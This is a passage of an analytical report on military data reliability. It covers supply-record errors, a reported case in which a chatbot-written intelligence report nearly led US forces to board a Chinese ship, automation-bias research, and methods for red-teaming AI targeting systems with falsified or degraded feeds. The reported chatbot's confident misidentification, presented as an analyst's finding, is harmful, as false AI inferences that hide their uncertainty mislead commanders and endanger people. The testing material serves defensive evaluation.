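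With four-day deliveries and a ten-day average, the ratio is at least 2.12 at each level. After three levels, a standard deviation of 20 tonnes in the unit's daily use becomes about 62 tonnes in the orders. If every level can see the unit's actual use, the figure falls to about 50 tonnes, so a shared database reduces the added variation but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging over 30 days reduces the figure to about 30 tonnes even without sharing, but the program will then be slow to detect that a battle has started.

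Missing receipts have a similar effect, because a unit that can't see that its order is on the way may order again. In *Preliminary Observations on the Effectiveness of Logistics Activities during Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2003), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found many duplicate supply orders in the Iraq war and blamed poor information about where supplies were. Meanwhile, hundreds of pallets and containers sat at distribution points.

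### How accurate military stock records are

The same GAO report found a $1.2 billion gap between what the US had shipped to Army units in the region and what those units said they had received. Some of the goods had probably arrived without being recorded, so the figure measures the discrepancy in the records rather than the actual loss. A planner would have had trouble telling lost goods from unrecorded deliveries.

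Twenty years later, GAO looked at F-35 fighter spare parts that contractors store for the Pentagon. It reported in May 2023 that the contractors had lost more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, since 2018, and that the programme office had reviewed less than 2% of the losses.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined equipment sent to Ukraine that needs extra monitoring, such as Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. By June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of this equipment, or about 59%. An overdue inventory means that the record is out of date, not necessarily that the equipment is missing.

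Records can also leave out stock that exists. Thomas Modly, then a senior US Navy official, said in 2019 that auditors had come across a warehouse in Jacksonville, Florida, with about $126 million of aircraft parts that were not in the Navy's inventory system. Within weeks of the parts being added to the system, units had ordered about $20 million worth, some for aircraft that couldn't fly without them.

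These cases come from places where auditors found trouble, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for military records as a whole. Better figures exist for retail. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), DeHoratius and Raman checked nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% didn't match the stock on the shelves. Many of the errors were small, and the stores were not under attack.

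The U.S. Army keeps its main supply and maintenance records in a system called GCSS-Army. The Army's *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (2026) reports that an exercise in May 2026 showed a growing need to connect such records with the applications troops use in the field. Where they don't connect, people have to copy figures across, which takes time and adds mistakes. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, said in June that the Army still had to work out how to control the "trust and validity" of logistics data (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026)).

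### What deliveries reveal to an enemy

An enemy who can read supply records may prefer to leave them unchanged, because supply movements can reveal an army's plans. In January 2022, US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Donated blood keeps for only about six weeks, so an army on exercise has little reason to send much of it forward. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the report, and Russia invaded the next month.

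In May 2025, agencies from the US, Britain, Germany and eight other countries published *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*. It describes how a unit of Russian military intelligence had targeted dozens of organisations since 2022, including companies that moved aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail. The hackers looked for accounts with shipment details, such as the sender, route, container number and contents. They also tried to get into cameras near border crossings and railway stations, mostly in Ukraine, to track the aid.

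The advisory describes spying and doesn't report that the hackers changed any shipments. But if they compromised an account that can edit deliveries, they could redirect a container or mark it as received.

Reed told senators that members of the public already track US transport ships and aircraft for fun, and that an enemy would do it to find targets. One of his remedies is to have AI vary the routes. If a depot picks at random among three equally good roads, an ambush on one road meets only a third of the convoys. Varying the routes helps much less if all three roads cross the same bridge, and it doesn't hide how much a base receives.

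Varied routes also make delivery times less predictable for the waiting unit. If a delivery takes four days on average with a standard deviation of one day, the reorder point for 95% protection rises from 466 to about 577 tonnes. The depot could tell the unit when to expect each convoy, but the Russian hackers were looking for that information.

### Counts, receipts, reserves and working by hand

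| Safeguard | What it corrects or covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical count | Any gap between the record and the shelf, whatever the cause | Goods on the way, and changes after the count | Staff time |
| Confirmation of receipt | Deliveries that went missing, went astray or never reached the records | What happens to the goods afterwards | A message for every delivery |
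| Reserve | A shortage from any cause, for a limited time | An error that continues after the reserve runs out | Storage, guards and transport |
| Manual fallback | Loss of the whole computer system | Errors already on the printed lists | Slower work and regular practice |

A physical count is the most direct way to correct a false or outdated stock record, because it doesn't rely on whoever entered the old figure. The person counting shouldn't see that figure beforehand, because they may be tempted to confirm it. A busy unit can count fuel and ammunition daily and less critical items, such as tent pegs, once a year.

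A warehouse count doesn't include goods that have already left, so the receiving unit needs to confirm their arrival. The database should record stock on hand, goods in transit and unfilled orders separately, and add a delivery to stock only when the unit confirms it. If an intruder may control the account normally used for confirmations, the unit should confirm by another route, such as radio. Even if a container's seal shows that nobody opened it on the way, the packer may have put in the wrong ammunition.

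People disagree about how much stock to hold in reserve. Aguirre, an Army logistics officer, argues that AI forecasts allow just-in-time delivery with smaller stockpiles. Reed calls just-in-time supply a "self-induced vulnerability", and Collins, an Army logistics manager, warns that it can fail under pressure. The stock example supports Reed and Collins. Even a perfect forecast of daily use would save only the 66-tonne margin, while covering an unnoticed three-day delay takes 300 tonnes. But a larger reserve gives the enemy a larger target, and it also needs to be counted, because the database may list stock that isn't there.

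In June 2017, the shipping company Maersk had to fall back on manual work after the destructive malware NotPetya disabled its computers. NotPetya, which the US and Britain attribute to Russian military intelligence, had spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Maersk's chairman said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that manual work had limited the drop in volume to about 20%. Maersk put the cost at up to $300 million.

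Luck helped Maersk recover from a malware attack. The servers that controlled access to its network kept copies of one another's data, and the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline, according to Andy Greenberg's account in Wired. A backup that is always connected can fail along with the original. A stock list printed every evening would give a supply unit an offline backup that is at most a day old.

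Working by hand also requires staff who know how to do it. The four or five people who used to compile Transcom's daily summary could do so again if the tool failed or its data became suspect, as long as the command keeps enough of them and they still practise.

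## Checking intelligence written with a chatbot

A quartermaster can check a doubtful stock figure by counting the shelf again, but an officer who doubts a sentence in an intelligence report has to find the evidence behind it. That is harder when a chatbot wrote the sentence. CNN reported that in spring 2026 an intelligence report written with a chatbot brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

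### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of how the claim arose. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

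Four people told CNN that the US military moved to intercept the Chinese ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found that the analyst had used a chatbot, and called off the boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* cautions that the public evidence can't show whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

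The other coverage repeats CNN, so the number of outlets that carried the story doesn't make it more credible. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The ship's name and the exact date are not public, according to Perfil. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is not known what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst had noticed the error.

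The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got its material. In Ynetnews' version, the system used signals intelligence stored in government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the mixture of open and secret material. If the tool searched a database, it may have retrieved the wrong records, and it could do the same for other analysts. If the analyst chose the material, any mistake in the selection was the analyst's, and putting secret intercepts into a commercial chatbot would also have been a security breach.

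The Pentagon did not answer CNN and has apparently neither confirmed nor denied its account. Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the underlying intelligence, did not answer CNN either. US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose story ran as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the case and the Minab strike (their letter is in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). On 29 October two House Democrats wrote to President Trump, mostly about his own use of chatbots. They cited the near miss and asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned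 by House duo*.

### A false input or a false inference

CNN's sources blamed the chatbot's identification of the cargo. That points to a false inference, meaning a wrong conclusion from inputs that may all have been true. But nobody has published the manifest or the intercepts, and one of them could have been wrong as well. A chatbot can also invent a statement that appears in none of its sources. The depot from earlier sections shows how these errors differ:

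| Error | What happens | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False input | An informant reports 100 soldiers at an empty depot, and the chatbot repeats it | A second source that doesn't rely on the informant |
| False inference | Fuel trucks really do arrive every day, and the chatbot concludes that a tank battalion is there | Someone who knows what else would need that much fuel |
| Invented statement | The draft cites a photograph of tanks that doesn't exist | Looking for the photograph |

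Better source records help with false inputs and invented statements, but much less with false inferences, because every cited report is genuine and accurately represented in the draft.

People make this error without AI. In 2001 and 2002 Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. The reports of the purchases were right, but the Robb-Silberman commission, which also investigated the Curveball case, found after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

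Cargo is easy to misread because so much equipment has both civilian and military uses. Suppose one cargo in 1,000 on some route includes parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and a chatbot given accurate manifests flags 90% of those cargoes and 2% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 45, but a flagged ship would still have only about a 4% chance of carrying such parts because they are so rare on that route. If analysts already had good reason to put the chance at 5%, the same flag would raise it to 70%. A reader therefore needs to know why analysts were looking at the ship.

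### What the standard format hides

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows where it came from, but once it is in a standard report, the next reader will assume that an analyst has examined the evidence. Chip's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), a Polish commentary, calls this the laundering of authority.

Rewriting can also remove doubts expressed in the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, even when the researchers asked for accuracy, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. In a cargo report, "these valves could be used in enrichment" might become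 "the ship is carrying enrichment valves". It is not known whether anything like that happened in the second AI step of the ship case.

The way an answer is written also affects how much readers trust it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate.

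A source grade can add to the false impression, because a reader who sees "B2" after the report on the depot's fuel trucks will probably apply it to the tank battalion too.

The officials in the ship case seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they investigated, so either the report lacked the kind of AI label that ODNI requires of intelligence agencies or people overlooked the label. According to Ynetnews, US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

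### How models handle documents that disagree

An intelligence file usually contains contradictions, old reports and weak sources. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) imitated such a file in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. For each question, they gave a model documents that supported several valid answers, mixed with false and irrelevant documents. The model had to report every valid answer and leave out the false ones. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did this on about a third of the questions.

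Outdated information can make a model's answers less accurate even when the model also has the current information. Ouyang and colleagues (2025) built a test called *HoH* from facts that had changed over time. They gave models the old and new versions together, and the old versions made the answers substantially less accurate. In an intelligence file, the depot's March report and a June report that the troops had left would be the same kind of pair.

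Models take some account of where a claim comes from. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models contradictory claims from different kinds of source. The models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the weaker source could reverse that preference. An enemy could exploit this double counting by planting the same rumour in several places.

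*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) sorts disagreements between sources by cause, such as outdated information, misinformation or a real difference of opinion. Models gave better answers when told to identify the kind of conflict, though they still made many errors.

Most of these experiments used public facts instead of intercepts and tested models that are now one or two generations old, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to the analyst's chatbot. The repetition result deserves more attention than the scores because it suggests a simple test for any new model. An analyst can give the model one weak report, then five copies of that report, and see whether the answer changes.

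A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. OpenAI's Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage guessing, because they give no credit for admitting ignorance. The company illustrated this with two of its models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
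| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini made almost three times as many errors as the other model, yet a score that counted only right answers would put it slightly ahead. An intelligence staff would much prefer the other model, because the answer "cannot tell from the manifest" would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

A headquarters can score the confidence its tool states as it would score an evaluator's numerical probabilities. If only 70 of 100 inferences that the tool rated at 90% prove true, analysts should read its 90% as 70%, at least for that kind of question.

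### How well people catch the errors

People stopped the boarding, which supporters of human control can fairly cite. Chip observes that a person was involved at every stage: one asked the chatbot and sent out the report, others prepared the operation, and someone caught the mistake. But one success is weak evidence of how often such a check works, because an error that nobody catches never becomes known as a near miss. One of CNN's sources said that this was not the only such hallucination in the intelligence community.

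In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group.

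The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty also affected how people responded.

Intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, may trust them too readily. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest looking at what an analyst knows about AI instead of their age. A short introductory course might lead cautious officers to trust AI too much, but this is untested, because the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, who may be easier to sway than trained analysts.

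In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), students and online volunteers saw brief images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately uncertain, so some deference was reasonable if participants assumed the robot could see more than they could.

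A reviewer should look at the manifest before reading what the chatbot wrote about it. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before judging a case themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

These volunteers had little at stake, but trained soldiers have made the same kind of mistake in combat. On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew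 could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, and they lacked the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### What a reviewer needs

The Patriot crew could not see enough, had too little time and had no independent source to consult. A staff with a report on a cargo ship is better placed in all three respects, provided that it actually checks the report.

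The reviewer has to see the original evidence. Someone who receives only the finished report can judge whether it sounds plausible, but false inferences usually sound plausible too. Suppose each reader of the finished text has a 20% chance of spotting a false conclusion. If their chances were independent, at least one of three readers would spot it 49% of the time, but they all read the same persuasive text, so the real figure could be close to 20%. One reviewer with the manifest and a 60% chance of spotting the error would do better than all three together.

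Faster drafting also gives reviewers more to check. If an analyst needs four hours to write a report and a reviewer needs one hour to check it, one reviewer can serve four analysts. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, each analyst needs a full-time reviewer. Without more reviewers, staff will either build up a backlog or check less. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI is already increasing the pressure to produce and distribute reports quickly.

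TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. Most of those were probably routine office work, but if one prompt in 100,000 put a serious falsehood into a report, every ten million prompts would produce 100 serious falsehoods.

Staff usually have time to review intelligence about a ship properly. At 15 knots, a ship covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, and a warship or drone can follow it while someone reads the manifest. The review may have to finish before the ship reaches port, but staff will know roughly when it will arrive.

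The independent source must not depend on whatever misled the chatbot. An intercepted phone call in which someone reads out the manifest does not corroborate it, but photographs of the loading or records from the port of departure could.

A different chatbot is a weak check on intelligence written with a chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between chatbots therefore deserves less weight than agreement between two people who worked separately.

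### Tracing each claim to its original report

A reviewer can begin by splitting the draft into single claims and opening the original report behind each one. A claim that no original states is an inference, even if the draft presents it as a fact. Here is how that might look for an imaginary report on a ship:

| Claim in the draft | Who produced it | Original evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
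| The ship sailed on 4 March | Port authority | Departure record | Supported |
| It carries 40 steel cylinders | Shipper | Line 12 of the manifest | Supported, if the manifest is honest |
| The buyer works for a weapons programme | Chatbot | An intercept that names a company with a similar name | Not supported |
| The cylinders are centrifuge parts | Chatbot | None | Unconfirmed inference |

The labels should stay with the claims when someone copies the claims into another document or puts them on a map. The entry for a machine-written inference should include the model's name and version, the analyst's question and the documents the model received. Another analyst can then repeat the question, leaving out a different document each time. If the model no longer reaches the conclusion when a particular intercept is left out, the conclusion is no more reliable than that intercept.

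A specialist who hasn't seen the chatbot's conclusion should then examine any inference on which the operation depends. The specialist should be asked "What are these cylinders for?" rather than "Could these be centrifuge parts?", which encourages a yes. The specialist should also name the most likely harmless use and say what evidence would distinguish it from the alarming one. The Energy Department's experts did something similar with the aluminium tubes. Their dissent reached the other agencies but didn't change the majority view, so a commander needs to see the specialist's answer as well as the final wording.

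Tracing all 12 claims in a draft takes an hour if each takes five minutes. When time is short, the reviewer should begin with the claims that would stop the operation if they proved false. Tracing three of those takes 15 minutes. If one of the 12 claims is wrong, three picked at random would have only a 25% chance of including it.

A real nuclear shipment could escape during the review. Commanders can reduce that risk by moving aircraft and boarding teams into position in the meantime, as long as nobody boards until the review is finished. These preparations are also dangerous because a Chinese crew or navy may react to them, so the review should start when the first planner asks for the report.

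The checking procedure also needs staff to run it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff its guidelines on AI, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The office also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Those projects were mainly targeting, surveillance and decision tools, but monitoring matters for chatbots too, because a headquarters that doesn't record its chatbot's errors won't know how many reviewers it needs.

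If the central claim fails the review, the author should withdraw the whole report instead of quietly correcting the sentence. Notice of the withdrawal has to reach any planners who copied the report's conclusion into their own documents.

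## Testing a system whose inputs cannot be trusted

A headquarters can withdraw an intelligence report once somebody finds an error in it. To estimate how many errors will go unnoticed, it has to test the system before relying on it, but the easiest tests to run use accurate, current data.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers give a targeting system accurate reports on 300 sites and it identifies all 300 correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when:

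$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such sites is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. At a 1% failure rate, a force that hit 1,000 targets in a day, as the US did at the start of the war with Iran, would hit ten wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

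If the 300 sites come from ten exercises, and all the sites in an exercise share the same weather, terrain and enemy, the test may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error put the limit at 26%.

More clean trials can't show what happens when the inputs are bad. Suppose 10% of real cases include a false or outdated report, and the system fails on half of those. Even if it never fails on a clean case, its overall failure rate is:

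$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%$$

That is five times the limit from the clean test, which covered only the other 90% of cases. A random sample of 300 cases from real operations would have included about 30 contaminated cases and about 15 failures.

Random testing isn't enough against an enemy, because the enemy chooses which false reports to send. Suppose one in 1,000 of the false reports an enemy could send would make a system fail. Testers who try 300 of them at random have a 74% chance of seeing no failure. An enemy with a copy of the software could keep trying reports until one worked, then use it every time. A red team should therefore search for failures in the same way and report how long it took to find the first one.

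Military buyers often rate new equipment by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also ignore data quality. Browne and Bailey would add five criteria that a system must meet before deployment: alignment with the commander's intent, confidence justified by tests, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Each criterion needs a pass mark, and they concede that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement.

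Maven's history shows how much the choice of test conditions matters. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those models date from around 2017, and the Pentagon's later figure of about 60% comes from a 2024 report. None of these figures describes the models in use in 2026 or measures how well the whole system handles a false feed.

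### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out the evidence and argument that a system will perform acceptably in stated conditions. Engineers have long used one form, the safety case, for aircraft and nuclear plants. Britain's defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a targeting system, that environment includes the enemy's attempts to deceive the system.

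The main claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 of the sites the system recommends for attack are in civilian use. The evidence would include 3,000 perfect clean trials, but these support the claim only while the assumptions about the inputs hold:

| Assumption about the inputs | Evidence for it | Who monitors it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site record rests on images less than six months old | Audit of a random sample of records | The database owner | The site comes off the target list until someone rechecks it |
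| At most one of the three feeds on a site is false | A chart of which feeds share a source or channel | The fusion cell | Staff quarantine the suspect feeds and stop recommendations that used them |
| Event times are right to within two minutes | Comparison with a clock that doesn't use satellite signals | Signals staff | The program widens its error margins |
| A silent partner has seen nothing | Regular "nothing seen" messages | The liaison officer | The map marks the feed as down |
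| The model is the version that testers examined | A hash of the model file | The system administrator | Staff return to the tested version |

If each of the five assumptions holds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold at once about 90% of the time. Even a system with fairly well-maintained feeds could therefore be outside its tested conditions about 10% of the time.

An assurance case can also look thorough and still be wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe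 because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

A long run of clean trials could lead people to make the same assumption about a targeting system. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so a separate team should try to disprove each assumption. The programme's managers shouldn't control that team's budget.

### Degrading the feeds

Testers can record an exercise in which they know where every vehicle really was, then play the recording into a separate copy of the system. They change one feed and compare the results with those from the unaltered recording.

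| Fault | What the testers do | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Cut off a feed without notice | Shows the gap and widens its uncertainty |
| Delay | Hold reports back for an hour but keep their event times | Places each report at the time of the observation |
| Duplication | Send one report through two partners in different words | Counts it once, or limits the combined weight |
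| Falsification | Change a truck's position or a building's label | Flags the conflict with another source, or declines to answer |

Testers can make a test harder by delaying a report and also deleting its event time. The system should then treat the report as undated, not as new.

Some failures appear only when two inputs are wrong or missing at once. Suppose a database lists a school as a barracks, but recent drone video shows a playground. If testers give the system both, it passes because the video contradicts the label. It also passes if they remove the video but correct the label. If they remove the video and leave the label wrong, it recommends the school as a target. Both faults were apparently present in the Minab strike.

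If each of four feeds can have any one of four faults, there are 16 cases with one faulty feed and 96 with two. Testers need 59 trials without a failure in each of the 16 single-fault cases, or 944 in total, to show with 95% confidence for each case that the failure rate is below 5%.

A full platform has many more data sources. Central Command's Maven drew on 179 in 2024, which would allow 716 single faults and about 255,000 pairs of faults. If one playback takes a minute, 100 computers could run every pair once in under two days. Exercises with real staff take far longer, so testers should use them for the pairs that did the most damage in playback.

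Staff shouldn't know which runs contain faults. If commanders announce a spoofing drill, everyone will be more suspicious than usual, so testers should also hide a few faults in exercises on other subjects. Staff also need realistic deadlines, because an officer who can find a false report in an hour may miss it when he has 72 seconds.

The testers must also keep their false reports out of live databases. Each false report needs a label that a clean-up program can read but the system under test can't, and someone should search the live system for those labels after the exercise.

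### Measuring the damage

A single accuracy score would hide most of what these tests can reveal. Testers should break down errors by the age of the data and compare them with the uncertainty that the system reports. An imaginary test of vehicle tracking might give these results:

| Age of the newest report | Average position error | Vehicles inside the area the system gives as 95% certain |
|---|---|---|
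| 5 minutes | 0.5 km | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 4 km | 88% |
| 2 hours | 15 km | 40% |

Any system's position errors will grow as reports age. This system's fault is that its stated uncertainty doesn't grow fast enough, so after two hours an officer who searches the marked area will usually find nothing.

Measuring how much accuracy falls when each feed is corrupted shows where extra checks would help most. Suppose the system identifies 92 of 100 sites correctly with sound feeds, 88 when a partner's reports are false and 71 when the site database is outdated. The losses are 4 and 21 sites, so the database should get the extra checks. If both faults together reduce the number to 55, the loss is 37 sites, 12 more than the two separate losses combined. At those 12 sites, one feed had been making up for errors in the other.

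Time to detection matters because the system keeps producing recommendations while a false feed goes unnoticed. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour claimed for Maven, a system would produce 100 in six minutes. Testers also have to count the runs in which nobody noticed the fault. If staff found it within ten minutes in seven runs and never found it in the other three, an average of only those seven would be badly misleading.

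More sensitive alarms detect a compromised feed sooner but also produce more false alarms. If the software checks 179 feeds every hour and wrongly flags a reliable feed 1% of the time, staff will receive about 43 false alarms a day. If an enemy takes over one feed a month, staff will have to pick out one real alarm among nearly 1,300 false ones.

The system should decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test cases lack enough evidence, and the system declines 80 of those and 45 of the other 900. Its rate of correct refusals is 80%, and its rate of needless refusals is 5%. Testers need both numbers, because a system that declined every case would also make 100% of the correct refusals. They should also check what staff do with a refusal, because it gives no protection if an officer reads "cannot tell" as "no civilians found".

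The buyer should set the pass marks before the tests begin, when nobody yet knows which ones the system will miss.

### Automated cross-checks

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that more automation would catch errors that people miss. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine proposes that AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

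They have a good case as far as coverage goes. Software can compare every site on a list of 1,000 with recent images and public maps, while a tired analyst may check only the ones that look odd. How many errors it removes depends on whether it finds different errors from the staff and whether the staff keep looking. Suppose people working alone catch 70 of 100 planted errors, and software working alone catches 60:

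| How people and software work together | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| People work alone | 30 |
| Their misses are independent | 12 |
| Software catches only errors that people would catch anyway | 30 |
| Misses are independent, but people relax and catch only 40 | 24 |
| People relax and catch only 40, all of which the software also catches | 40 |

Adding the software could cut the errors from 30 to 12 or raise them to 40. Testers can measure the effect by giving the same planted errors to staff without the software, to the software alone, and to staff who use it.

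Public evidence gives some reason to worry that staff aren't properly reviewing the software's output. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, which features Manson, describes operators increasingly clicking "accept" without being able to see what the machine has found or why. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI. There is still a case for cross-checks, but anyone who claims that the software adds a second layer of review needs evidence that review by staff, the first layer, is still working.

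### Maven in Somalia

Results from real strikes could in principle answer questions that exercises can't. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, looked at US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
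| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, but the rise in strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, roughly 35 more than before, compared with the actual increase of 54.

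The change in risk per strike is less certain. If the true chance of civilian casualties in a strike had not changed, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would still appear about a quarter of the time with this many strikes. The counts are also minimums, and some of the strikes are only alleged.

US rules for strikes changed in the same period. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities" that spring, and 47 in 2018, which is just under four a month in both periods. The pace had therefore already risen before Maven arrived, and it hardly changed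 in Maven's first year. Amnesty counted 24 more strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to that later surge, but the counts can't show whether it did.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia. The figures support that conclusion but don't show that AI increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which jointly published the analysis, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. Testing either view would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months, but the military keeps secret how many strikes used it.

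One case in the same analysis shows why counting correct detections isn't enough. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, the detection would still count as a success in a test of image recognition, because there was a vehicle.

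### Who answers for the data

For the Minab target, the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the database, Palantir supplied Maven but denied responsibility for the underlying data, and Central Command ran the strikes. The April doctrine, as NDTV describes it, makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever automated tools they use. But it doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the database correct, because commanders can't update every record themselves.

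Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI helps choose the target. They would also require human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, and logs that investigators can read. This would prevent an organisation from blaming "the system". But an officer accountable for hundreds of targets a day might take the blame for records he couldn't check or edit.

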